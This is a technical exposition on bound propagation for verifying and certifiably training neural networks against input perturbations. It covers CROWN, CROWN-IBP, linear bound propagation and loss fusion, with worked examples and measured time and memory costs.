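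Problems with few inputs are common in verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the input dimensions of 25 groups of test problems, seven of which have at most six inputs. One of these, cGAN, joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated image. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs: a distance and four noise values. Bounding every pixel of a 64 × 64 generated image takes at least 4,096 rows in a backward pass, while forward mode needs five columns.

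The same competition has problems in which only part of a large input may change. One set of networks predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 input values, and its robustness problems perturb between 2 and 16 of them. For VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. VGGNet16's first layer has 224 × 224 × 64 neurons, so each perturbed value adds a column of 3.2 million entries, or 13 MB. All 150,528 columns would take 1.9 TB.

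Several verifiers in the competition use zonotopes or star sets, which are also sets carried forward through the network. These describe each layer's values as a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors called generators. A box around an image starts with one generator per perturbed input, so memory again grows with D_x. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a star-set verifier, reports this limit for video, where more or larger frames add generators and increase the memory and time needed for each sample.

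### The worst case over many inputs

D_x also affects how tight the bounds are, because the worst-case term for a box includes the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on of all perturbed inputs:

ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_{D_x}|)

If each input i has its own radius dᵢ, the term becomes the sum of |aᵢ|dᵢ, and a fixed input contributes nothing because its radius is zero.

This sum has more terms for a larger image, so it grows in proportion to D_x if the average absolute coefficient stays the same. With an average of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 47 for a 224 × 224 image. But the size of the coefficients generally changes with resolution. For example, if a network for larger images first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels and then applies the network for the smaller images, each old coefficient a becomes four coefficients of a/4. The sum of absolute values then stays the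 same, and the bound is exactly as tight as before.

The sum can also grow at a rate between these two cases. Standard initialisation of a fully connected layer gives weights a typical size proportional to 1/√D_x, so the sum for a first-layer neuron grows with √D_x and doubles when the image side doubles. If the first layer is convolutional, the number of inputs to each neuron depends on the filter size, so that layer's worst-case term does not change with resolution. Any growth must come from later layers, where it depends on the trained weights and the number of unstable neurons.

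The formula alone therefore doesn't show that bounds get looser at higher resolution. Comparing published results across datasets doesn't show this either, since researchers often choose a smaller ε for larger images. Xu and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 1/255 on 64 × 64 images.

Dimension has a more direct effect when the perturbation set is a Euclidean ball. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. With 3,072 dimensions, this factor is about 55. A method that describes a hidden layer by separate intervals has to make its relaxation valid over such a box, including corners that the network can't reach. The paper's method keeps more of the original shape, and it raised verified accuracy by 17%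 to 57.5% over earlier methods on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

If an adversary may change any k pixels, D_x still covers the whole image, but the worst case includes only the k largest contributions. This limit may tighten the bounds of early convolutional neurons very little. *FocusBranch* (2026), on verification against such attacks, notes that a sparse bound has non-zero contributions from only about as many pixels as the filter covers. Even a small k can therefore cover a large share of those pixels.

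### Using a small input dimension

With few inputs, a verifier can also tighten its bounds by splitting the perturbation set into smaller boxes. Li and colleagues describe a rule that splits the input contributing most to the worst-case term. This is the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range. If two inputs have coefficients 3 and 0.5 and ranges of length 1 and 4, their contributions are 3 and 2, so the rule splits the first input even though the second has the wider range.

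Halving every box 15 times produces 32,768 boxes, about the number that a GPU can process together. With five inputs, this can divide each input's range into eight parts. With 3,072 inputs, at least 3,057 of them keep their full range in every box, so splitting the input helps much less with images.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks each input box by reusing the linear bounds on neurons, in terms of the input, that bound propagation has already computed. When a verifier considers only the case where some neuron is negative, the linear bound on that neuron rules out part of the box. The verifier can then compute tighter bounds over what is left. Each linear bound kept for this purpose requires storing D_x coefficients, one per input dimension.

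Researchers can sometimes reduce the input dimension of an image problem by changing what the perturbation set describes. In one competition problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The problem's designers placed an image generator in front of this controller, so the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) instead covers the images that result from small changes in camera angle. It bounds the pixels by piecewise-linear functions and computes the hidden-layer bounds from these linear constraints rather than from fixed intervals, which would let every pixel vary independently.

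A proof over a generator's inputs covers only images that the generator can produce, not arbitrary changes to individual pixels. The added image computation also needs its own bounds. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), bound propagation through image-to-image transformations often gives loose or uninformative results.

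## Interval bounds for hidden layers and one backward pass for the output

Full CROWN spends almost all of its time bounding hidden neurons, and it uses those bounds only to place the relaxation lines. Interval bound propagation can supply these bounds in about the time of two forward passes, whatever the input dimension. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 for certified training, uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a single backward pass to bound the output margins. The auto_LiRPA library calls the general form of this combination IBP+Backward.

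### The two passes

For one image and its perturbation set, the computation goes as follows.

1. **Interval pass.** The program carries intervals forward from the input and stores l and u for every hidden neuron. It multiplies the margin matrix C into the last layer's weights, so the same pass also ends with an interval lower bound on each margin.
2. **Relaxation.** From l and u, the program works out which ReLUs are unstable and draws the upper and lower line for each of them.
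3. **Backward pass.** The coefficient matrix starts as C times the last layer's weights, with one row for each wrong class. The program takes it back through the relaxed network to the input.
4. **Worst case.** The closed-form worst case of each row gives a second, usually tighter, lower bound on each margin.

In training, Zhang and colleagues combine the two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) × interval bound + β × backward bound

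Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss still bounds the worst case. Training starts with a tiny ε and gradually raises it to its target, usually while lowering β, the weight on the backward bound, from 1 to 0. The tighter backward bound guides the early phase, when interval bounds alone are often too loose for training to converge. Once β reaches 0, training uses only interval bounds. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, β stayed at 1 throughout.

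### Which costs disappear

CROWN-IBP avoids the large coefficient matrices of the hidden layers, the quadratic growth with depth, and the need to write convolutions out as full weight matrices. The running time shows the effect of the first two. For a network with L layers of n neurons and K classes, full CROWN takes the time derived earlier:

O(Ln²(Ln + K))

Multiplied out, this is L²n³ for the hidden-layer passes plus KLn² for the output pass.

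CROWN-IBP replaces the n³ term with an interval pass, which takes about 2Ln² multiplications. The backward pass for the output stays as it was, so the total is 2Ln² + (L − 1)Kn², or

O(KLn²)

Running time now grows linearly with depth, because the program visits each layer once going forward and once going back. For the network with six layers of 500 neurons and ten classes, the interval pass takes about as long as 2 forward passes, and bounding the nine margins takes as long as 9 more. Full CROWN took as long as roughly 1,700 forward passes on the same network.

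The coefficient matrices shrink from n × n to K × n. For the convolutional layer with 65,536 neurons, a matrix with K = 9 rows takes 2.4 MB, compared with 17.2 GB for the matrix between two such layers.

### Why transposed convolutions are enough

A convolution is a linear layer, but its weight matrix is very large and repeats the same few filter weights in every row, so ordinary programs never build it. Full CROWN bounds a convolutional layer by multiplying its weights by those of the previous layer. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPUs have no efficient operation for computing that product directly from two sets of filters. Existing programs either wrote out at least one of the matrices in full or used general sparse matrices, and both approaches run inefficiently on GPUs.

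CROWN-IBP's backward pass starts from the last layer, which is small and fully connected, so it only has to multiply a few rows by one convolution at a time. It does this with a transposed convolution, which needs only the filter weights. The transposed convolution spreads each coefficient over the patch of inputs to the corresponding neuron and adds the contributions where patches overlap.

Take a filter with weights 1 and 2 that slides over three values:

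z₁ = h₁ + 2h₂

z₂ = h₂ + 2h₃

Suppose the row reaching this layer is [3, −1]. The coefficient 3 contributes 3h₁ + 6h₂, and the coefficient −1 contributes −h₂ − 2h₃. Adding them gives the row [3, 5, −2] for h₁, h₂ and h₃. Deep learning libraries already have a fast version of this operation.

A program could carry the rows for hidden neurons back in the same way, starting from the identity matrix. The problem of unfolded convolutions therefore came more from the programs available at the time than from full CROWN itself. A single layer of the example would still need 65,536 rows.

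### Random projections and measured training times

A year before CROWN-IBP, Eric Wong and colleagues reduced the time and memory needed for the convex adversarial polytope, an earlier training method whose bound pass is very similar to CROWN's. They kept linear bounds for the hidden layers but estimated part of them with random projections.

The worst-case term of a hidden neuron is ε times the sum of the absolute values in its row of A. A program can estimate this sum by taking the dot product of the row with many random vectors, whose entries are drawn independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Each dot product is a Cauchy variable scaled by exactly this sum, so the median absolute value of the dot products estimates the sum.

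The program can compute these products without computing A, by multiplying the random vectors by the first layer's weights and carrying the results forward. With 50 vectors, it handles 50 columns instead of the n rows of A. This works because the method gives both relaxation lines of a ReLU the same slope, so the relaxed network has the same coefficients for every row. Each layer of relaxed ReLUs adds another sum of absolute values and needs its own random columns, so the time still grows with the square of the depth. The estimate can also be too low, which is acceptable for a training loss but not for a proof.

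The polytope method's eightfold time and fourfold memory on a small MNIST network, given earlier, already include the savings from 50 projections. Zhang and colleagues also timed complete training runs on GPUs with 11 GB of memory:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Polytope with 50 projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 4 and 8 filters | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional layers, 16 to 32 filters | 364 s | 954 s | 35,518 s |
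| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers, 64 to 128 filters | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 to 64 filters | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 convolutional layers, 64 to 128 filters (4 GPUs) | 40,496 s | 91,288 s | no result |

In the third row, CROWN-IBP took about an hour and the polytope method about 45 hours. For some networks, the polytope method needed a smaller batch size to fit into memory. Without projections, it was mostly limited to the smallest networks.

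With ten classes, CROWN-IBP needs the equivalent of 11 forward passes and IBP needs 2, so based on the number of multiplications, CROWN-IBP should take about 5.5 times as long. In these runs, it took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. The backward pass ran only while ε was rising, and Zhang and colleagues add that CROWN-IBP uses the GPU better than IBP does.

The overhead was somewhat larger in one of two later measurements. According to *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, CROWN-IBP used 1.9 times as much GPU time per epoch as IBP on MNIST and 4.2 times as much on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 runs used four GPUs for CROWN-IBP and two for IBP, so part of that difference may come from splitting the work across more GPUs.

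### Linear bounds for the hidden layers without full backward passes

Lyu and colleagues looked for hidden-layer bounds that are tighter than intervals but need less memory than full CROWN. Their relaxed version of CROWN generalises the shortcut described earlier by letting the pass for each layer go back through at most v layers, instead of one, before it reuses the linear bounds already computed. A larger v gives tighter bounds but takes more time, because the number of steps grows with vL.

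They call the version with v = 1 linear bound propagation, or LBP, a name that also describes the whole family of methods. The *Supplementary Materials* include a proof that LBP is equivalent to forward mode whenever the relaxation lines have no negative slopes, which is always true of the ReLU lines used here. CROWN-LBP, which adds one backward pass for the output, is therefore the Forward+Backward hybrid described earlier.

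When every unstable ReLU has a lower slope of 0, full CROWN bounds are guaranteed to be at least as tight as CROWN-LBP bounds, which are at least as tight as LBP bounds, which are at least as tight as IBP bounds. CROWN-IBP bounds are also guaranteed to be at least as tight as IBP bounds.

On a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, LBP and CROWN-LBP gave output ranges 10 to 1,000 times narrower than those of IBP and CROWN-IBP.

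Like any forward-mode computation, LBP carries one column for every perturbed input, so on images it suits verification better than training.

### How loose hidden-layer bounds affect the output

On a box, CROWN-IBP and full CROWN give the same result for a network with one hidden layer, because intervals are exact there. They can differ when there are two or more hidden layers. Suppose we add a neuron with output ReLU(z − 3) to the two-input example, where z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). Since z is at most 2, this output is always 0.

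- Intervals put z in [0, 4] and z − 3 in [−3, 1], so the output is at most 1.
- CROWN-IBP also uses [−3, 1] and treats the new neuron as unstable. The upper line through (−3, 0) and (1, 1) is z/4. The backward pass then uses z ≤ x₁ + 2 and finds that the output is at most 0.75.
- Full CROWN first bounds z by its own backward pass, which gives z ≤ 3. The input of the new neuron is then never positive, so the neuron is stable and the output is exactly 0.

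CROWN-IBP's backward pass uses the relation between y₁ and y₂, but the intervals have already fixed the upper line of the last ReLU. For an interval from −R to R, that line is y/2 + R/2. Terms with opposite signs can cancel in the coefficients, but the intercepts only loosen the bound, so every wide interval adds to the error.

In a deep network, the intervals can become very wide. With standard random initial weights, the absolute values of the weights into a neuron with 500 inputs add up to about 25. If every interval is centred on zero, each ReLU halves the interval's width, so the intervals become about 12.6 times as wide from one layer to the next. By the fifth hidden layer, they are about 25,000 times as wide as in the first. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide to a trained network.

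### How many images each method verifies

Müller and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 test images per network. They compared CROWN-IBP with GPUPoly, their GPU version of DeepPoly, which bounds the hidden layers with backward passes. The table includes only images that the network classifies correctly.

| Network | Training | ε | Correct | CROWN-IBP verified | Full backward bounds verified |
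|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×500 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| CIFAR-10, 6×500 | Ordinary | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 | 4,519 |
| MNIST, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |
| MNIST, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 |
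| CIFAR-10, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

On the three ordinary networks, CROWN-IBP verified none of the images and GPUPoly's full backward bounds verified 20,695. Rounding errors don't explain this gap, because only GPUPoly allows for them, which if anything favours CROWN-IBP.

Adversarial training doesn't make CROWN-IBP as effective as full backward bounds either. On a residual network with 311,000 neurons trained on attacked images, CROWN-IBP again verified none of the 768 images, while full backward bounds verified 651. The network was robust on most of the images, but its training hadn't encouraged tight interval bounds.

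Training with CROWN-IBP tightens a network's interval bounds, since loose intervals raise the loss and the optimiser changes the weights to lower it. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the backward bound and the interval bound on the margins during training. The difference was large when ε began to rise and close to zero by the end of the schedule.

The networks adapt largely by having fewer unstable neurons. Müller and colleagues attribute CROWN-IBP's better results on certifiably trained networks to this reduction. Lyu and colleagues found that most neurons in such networks become dead, meaning their input is never positive in the perturbation set. All the methods treat a dead ReLU as the constant zero. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture, most neurons were unstable under interval bounds, including nearly all in the later layers.

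An experiment in the *Supplementary Materials* supports this explanation. It used a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, with each ReLU replaced by a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The weights stayed the same. As the slope increased, the gap between interval and linear bounds widened, and at a slope of 0.01 LBP was already much tighter than IBP.

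The network tested at ε = 0.258 shows that the adaptation has limits. It was also trained with CROWN-IBP, yet the full backward bounds verified 3,051 more images. Its label, IBP_large_0.2, suggests a training radius of 0.2. If so, the test radius was larger than the one at which training had tightened the network's intervals. The network with nearly equal counts at ε = 0.3 is labeled 0.4, which suggests that it was tested within its training radius.

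These counts probably differ from CROWN's poor result, given earlier, on an MNIST network trained with IBP because DeepPoly keeps the best of its candidate bounds. One candidate comes from the intervals of the last hidden layer, so DeepPoly's result is never looser than that of plain interval propagation. CROWN keeps only the bound it reaches at the input, which can be looser than IBP's if the lower slope is unsuitable.

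### The remaining factor of K

CROWN-IBP's backward pass still has one row for each wrong class. The table counts the interval pass as two forward passes. The memory figures are for one coefficient matrix at a layer of 65,536 neurons:

| Classes | Rows | Time in forward passes | Memory per image | Memory for a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 2.4 MB | 0.3 GB |
| 200 | 199 | 201 | 52 MB | 6.7 GB |
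| 1,000 | 999 | 1,001 | 262 MB | 33.5 GB |

With ten classes, the backward pass is practical even in training. With 200, the batch's matrix for this one layer takes up more than half the memory of an 11 GB GPU, and training has to keep one for every layer. With 1,000 classes, three layers of this size need about 100 GB. A training step would take about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one if GPU time grew in proportion to the number of multiplications. The measurements with ten classes suggest that the real factor would be somewhat lower.

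CROWN-IBP's speed advantage over full CROWN also depends on the number of classes, K. In the network with six layers of 500 neurons, full CROWN takes about 150 times as long as CROWN-IBP with ten classes, but less than three times as long with 1,000. In a convolutional network with 262,144 hidden neurons, CROWN-IBP is still hundreds of times faster with 1,000 classes, because the neurons far outnumber the classes.

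Loss fusion removes the factor of K from training by bounding the loss itself, which is a single number, instead of each margin.

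## Loss fusion: removing the dependence on the number of classes

A training step combines the margin bounds into a single loss and computes its gradient. CROWN-IBP carries a separate row back to the input for every wrong class and combines the results afterwards. Loss fusion, a technique from Xu and colleagues, combines the classes first and then carries back a single row, however many classes there are.

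### Treating the loss as the output

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Let tᵢ be the score of class i minus the score of the correct class, so tᵢ is a margin with its sign reversed. With K classes, the loss is

L = log S, where S = exp(t₁) + exp(t₂) + … + exp(t_K)

The correct class has t = 0 and always contributes 1. Each wrong class adds a term that grows with its score.

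Without fusion, the program uses a separate row of the backward bound pass to compute an upper bound uᵢ on each tᵢ, then substitutes these bounds into the formula. The result is a valid bound on the loss because S increases with every tᵢ.

With fusion, the program treats S as the network's output. The sum and the exponentials become a few more operations at the end of the network, and the backward bound pass starts from there. Only the exponential is new, and it needs a relaxation just as a ReLU does. Because it is convex, it lies on or below its chord, the straight line that joins its two end points on an interval [l, u]:

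exp(t) ≤ e^l + c(t − l), with c = (e^u − e^l)/(u − l)

The sum of all the chords is a single linear function of the tᵢ, and therefore of the scores. The computation goes as follows.

1. **Interval pass.** As in CROWN-IBP, the program carries intervals forward, but it continues to the end of the network, which also gives an interval for every tᵢ.
2. **Chords.** Each interval gives a slope cᵢ and a constant. For the correct class, the interval is the single point 0 and the term is exactly 1.
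3. **One row.** The slopes form a row with K entries. The program multiplies this row by the matrix that turns scores into the tᵢ, then by the last layer's weights, and takes it back through the relaxed network to the input.
4. **Worst case.** The closed-form worst case over the perturbation set gives an upper bound on S, and its logarithm is an upper bound on the loss.

Every exponential enters the sum with a positive sign, so the pass needs only an upper linear bound for each. The logarithm needs no relaxation because it is an increasing function and the program applies it to the computed bound on the sum.

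The slope cᵢ is the average value of exp(t) over the interval. As the perturbation set shrinks to a point, cᵢ approaches exp(tᵢ), which is the derivative of S with respect to tᵢ. In that limit, the starting row is the same as in an ordinary gradient computation for S. Wrong classes with high scores have the largest entries in the row, and classes with very low scores have little effect.

Early in training, when intervals are wide, exp(t) can overflow, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic once t exceeds about 88. Subtracting the largest uᵢ from every tᵢ before taking the exponentials, and adding it back after the logarithm, avoids this without changing the bound.

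### An example with three classes

Suppose that a classifier has three classes, and that for the two wrong ones

t₁ = −2 + s

t₂ = −1 − s

where s is an input that ranges over [−1, 1]. Then t₁ lies in [−3, −1] and t₂ in [−2, 0].

Bounding each class separately means inserting the two largest values, −1 and 0:

S ≤ 1 + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 2.368

The loss is therefore at most log 2.368 = 0.862. But t₁ reaches −1 only at s = 1, and t₂ reaches 0 only at s = −1, so no single input produces both.

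For the fused bound, the chords are

exp(t₁) ≤ 0.159t₁ + 0.527

exp(t₂) ≤ 0.432t₂ + 1

Adding them to the 1 from the correct class and substituting the definitions of t₁ and t₂ gives

S ≤ 0.159t₁ + 0.432t₂ + 2.527 = 1.777 − 0.273s

The largest value is at s = −1, where the bound on S is 2.050 and the bound on the loss is log 2.050 = 0.718. In the combined row, the rise of one class partly cancels the fall of the other.

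The fused bound is exact here because S is convex in s, so its maximum is at one end of the range, and the chords meet the exponentials at both ends. With many inputs, the worst input for the sum usually leaves some of the tᵢ in the middle of their intervals, where the chord lies above the exponential, so the bound is looser.

### The theorem and its proof

Xu and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the intervals, fusion gives a bound at least as tight as the separate one. The main text of their paper states the result for a lower bound on S, which can't be right. In the example, S falls to 1.446 at s = 0.5, so any lower bound on S is at most 1.446 and its logarithm is at most 0.369, below the true worst loss of 0.718. Minimising that logarithm in training would give no guarantee about the worst case.

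The proof in the appendix is right to use an upper bound on S throughout. The worst loss is the logarithm of the largest S, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. The proof then compares two relaxations of exp(t) on the same interval [l, u]. The separate method in effect replaces exp(t) with the constant e^u, while fusion replaces it with the chord, which is below e^u everywhere except at t = u, where the two are equal.

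Fusion therefore helps only when the classes can't all reach their upper limits at the same input. With two classes, there is only one exponential to bound. Its chord equals e^u at the worst point, and under the theorem's condition both methods give the same loss.

The theorem applies only when both methods use the same lower and upper limits on the margins. In practice they generally don't, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the proof. With loss fusion, the margins become one more hidden layer, and their limits come from interval propagation. Without it, the upper limits uᵢ come from the backward bound pass and are usually tighter. The theorem then does not establish which method gives the smaller loss.

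The example shows how much this matters. Suppose that interval propagation gives limits for t₁ and t₂ that are too wide by some amount at each end, while the backward pass still finds the exact ones. The table gives the resulting bounds on the loss:

| Excess width at each end | Intervals only | Fused | Separate backward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.862 | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| 0.25 | 1.014 | 0.810 | 0.862 |
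| 0.5 | 1.180 | 0.922 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 1.551 | 1.198 | 0.862 |

The fused bound is tighter than the separate bounds when the intervals are nearly exact and looser once the excess reaches about 0.4. With two classes it is never tighter, because a chord over a wider interval lies further above the exponential.

Wide intervals loosen the bound because the exponential magnifies them. On an interval from −5 to 5, the chord is 74 at the midpoint, where the exponential is 1. Intervals of this size are common at the start of training. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculate that with a widely used random weight initialization, a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs widens the average interval by a factor of about 45.

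In every row of the table, the fused bound is below the bound from intervals alone. This comparison satisfies the theorem's condition, because both methods use the same intervals for the margins. But the proof also assumes that the backward pass never gives a looser result than the intervals it started from. For ReLU networks, only a lower slope of 0 guarantees this.

The two-input network from earlier is a counterexample. Let the only wrong class have t = −z, where z is the sum of the two ReLUs. Interval bounds give −4 ≤ t ≤ 0, so S ≤ 2. With a lower slope of 1, the backward pass gives only t ≤ 2. The chord's value at t = 2 is 1.491, so the bound becomes S ≤ 2.491. With a lower slope of 0, the backward pass gives t ≤ 0 and S ≤ 2, as the intervals do.

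Xu and colleagues suggest using the slope of 0 when training ReLU networks with loss fusion. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that CROWN-IBP with the slope that minimises the area between the two lines is not strictly more precise than IBP, although in practice its precision lies between IBP's and DeepPoly's.

### The saving in time and memory

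Loss fusion reduces the backward bound pass for the output to one row, which cuts its time from O(Kr) to O(r), the same order as IBP and an ordinary forward pass. Counting as before, the interval pass and the single row together take about as long as 3 forward passes for any number of classes. Without fusion, the total is about 11 forward passes for ten classes and 1,001 for 1,000 classes.

K still appears in the last layer, which has one score per class, but an ordinary forward pass has to compute those scores too.

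The memory for coefficients falls in the same proportion. At a layer of 65,536 neurons, one row takes 0.26 MB per image, or 34 MB for a batch of 128. The 999 rows for 1,000 classes take 33.5 GB for the same batch.

Fusion would save little in full CROWN, where the passes for the hidden layers take most of the time. Those passes can't be merged in the same way, because each hidden neuron needs its own bounds before CROWN can relax it.

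### Measured cost with fixed batch sizes

Xu and colleagues timed four training methods on four Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs with 44 GB of memory in total. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 colour photographs that they cropped to 56 × 56. CNN-7 is a plain seven-layer convolutional network. DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt are larger networks with branches or shortcuts between layers.

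All four methods used the same batch size on a given dataset. According to the results caption, this was 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny-ImageNet, but the main text lists 256 for everything. The caption is more likely to be right, because in a separate test the fused method could fit at most 110 Tiny-ImageNet images with WideResNet.

The table gives the time per epoch, meaning one pass over the training images, and the GPU memory:

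| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22.1 s, 6.6 GB | 54.4 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 90.8 s, 27.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 19.4 s, 7.2 GB | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 74.8 s, 22.0 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.8 s, 4.7 GB | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 132.7 s, 43.7 GB | 55.8 s, 18.6 GB |
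| Tiny-ImageNet, CNN-7 | 56.7 s, 4.2 GB | 112.1 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163.3 s, 10.6 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 135.2 s, 8.6 GB | 318.8 s, 20.6 GB | out of memory | 514.0 s, 34.8 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 133.1 s, 10.9 GB | 407.7 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 635.5 s, 39.1 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 92.6 s, 4.3 GB | 191.3 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 337.8 s, 11.7 GB |

Without fusion, CROWN-IBP ran out of memory on every Tiny-ImageNet network and on two of the four CIFAR-10 networks. On ResNeXt, it fit in memory with 0.3 GB to spare.

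The fused method took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as IBP and used 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory. Based on the operation count, the time ratio should be 1.5, since the fused method needs three forward passes and IBP needs two. The ratios are no higher with 200 classes than with ten, as O(r) implies. The fused method took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training.

On the two networks where both versions ran, fusion made training 1.7 and 2.4 times as fast and cut memory use by factors of 2.0 and 2.4. Both speed-ups are smaller than the factor of 11/3, or about 3.7, expected from the operation count. As in the earlier timings of CROWN-IBP, time grew less than in proportion to the number of rows, probably because a GPU processes several rows together more efficiently than a single row.

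The paper also gives each figure as a multiple of ordinary training. The multiple for IBP on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet is wrong. The paper prints 2.55, but IBP took 43.65 seconds against 19.39 for ordinary training, which is 2.25 times as long. The other multiples match the times and memory figures to within about 0.02.

### Measured cost with the largest batches that fit

A fixed batch leaves much of the GPU idle for the methods that need little memory. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues repeated the timings with the largest batch that each method could fit on the same four GPUs. The table gives the time per epoch, with the batch size in brackets:

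| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 7.6 s (9,500) | 11.2 s (3,000) | 46.5 s (600) | 28.2 s (1,700) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 9.2 s (2,500) | 37.3 s (800) | 187.5 s (150) | 74.5 s (400) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 12.1 s (3,000) | 37.7 s (1,000) | 236.7 s (160) | 65.7 s (550) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 6.8 s (4,000) | 19.7 s (1,200) | 130.4 s (260) | 43.7 s (700) |
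| Tiny-ImageNet, CNN-7 | 22.2 s (3,600) | 56.5 s (1,100) | 4,344 s (12) | 98.0 s (600) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet | 50.6 s (800) | 223.6 s (240) | out of memory | 474.7 s (120) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 98.0 s (600) | 370.7 s (200) | out of memory | 604.7 s (110) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 21.5 s (3,200) | 59.4 s (900) | 5,581 s (12) | 119.3 s (500) |

On CIFAR-10, fusion made training 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. On Tiny-ImageNet, CROWN-IBP without fusion ran on two networks, but only with three images per GPU, and took 44 and 47 times as long as the fused version. Without fusion, DenseNet and WideResNet didn't fit in memory even with one image per GPU.

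These results agree with the gain of about 50 times given in the library's documentation, auto_LiRPA's *Examples*. The paper somewhat overstates the gain by describing it as two orders of magnitude. The operation count predicts a gain of 67 times for 200 classes.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the schedule raises ε over 400 epochs, and the backward pass runs throughout that phase. For CNN-7, those epochs would take 20 days without loss fusion and 11 hours with it.

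The fused method looks less cheap in this comparison than with fixed batches. It took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as IBP and 3.7 to 9.4 times as long as ordinary training, because the cheaper methods gained more from larger batches. Which comparison is more relevant depends on how researchers choose the batch size. They often keep it small because very large batches can reduce accuracy, and for such runs the fixed-batch figures are the better guide. (The paper prints another incorrect multiple here, giving IBP on the CIFAR-10 CNN-7 as 1.54 times ordinary training, where the times give 1.47.)

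Shi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on auto_LiRPA, later timed the fused method on a single RTX 2080 Ti. While ε was rising, training a CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 took 78.5 seconds per epoch, 43% longer than the 54.8 seconds for IBP. Over all 160 epochs, the fused method took only 22% longer than IBP, because it used the backward pass in just 80 of them.

### Effect on the trained networks

Training on the looser fused loss still produced robust networks in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. They trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 2,000 epochs, and 66.62% of the test images were either misclassified or not certified, compared with 69.56% for IBP with the same network and schedule. CROWN-IBP without fusion had reached 66.94% in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, with a different network and 3,200 epochs.

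Training followed the β schedule of the original CROWN-IBP, so the last epochs used only interval bounds. With loss fusion there are no separate margin bounds to average, but a program can average the two upper bounds on S instead, and the average is also a valid upper bound.

The advantage over IBP disappeared with shorter training schedules. Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 with batch normalisation, which rescales neuron values, after every layer. With 160 epochs, the verified error (the share of images misclassified or not certified) averaged 69.67% for fused CROWN-IBP and 67.01% for plain IBP. With 70 epochs, the averages were 71.29% and 69.88%. They report that the fused method tends to need more epochs for good results, but that training without fusion requires much more computation and cannot scale.

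Researchers have since tended to decide whether to use loss fusion based on the number of classes. Lyu and colleagues say that it made CROWN-IBP training possible for large networks on Tiny-ImageNet and on downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. According to auto_LiRPA's documentation, it is essential for both datasets. The library's training script for CIFAR-10 also uses it.
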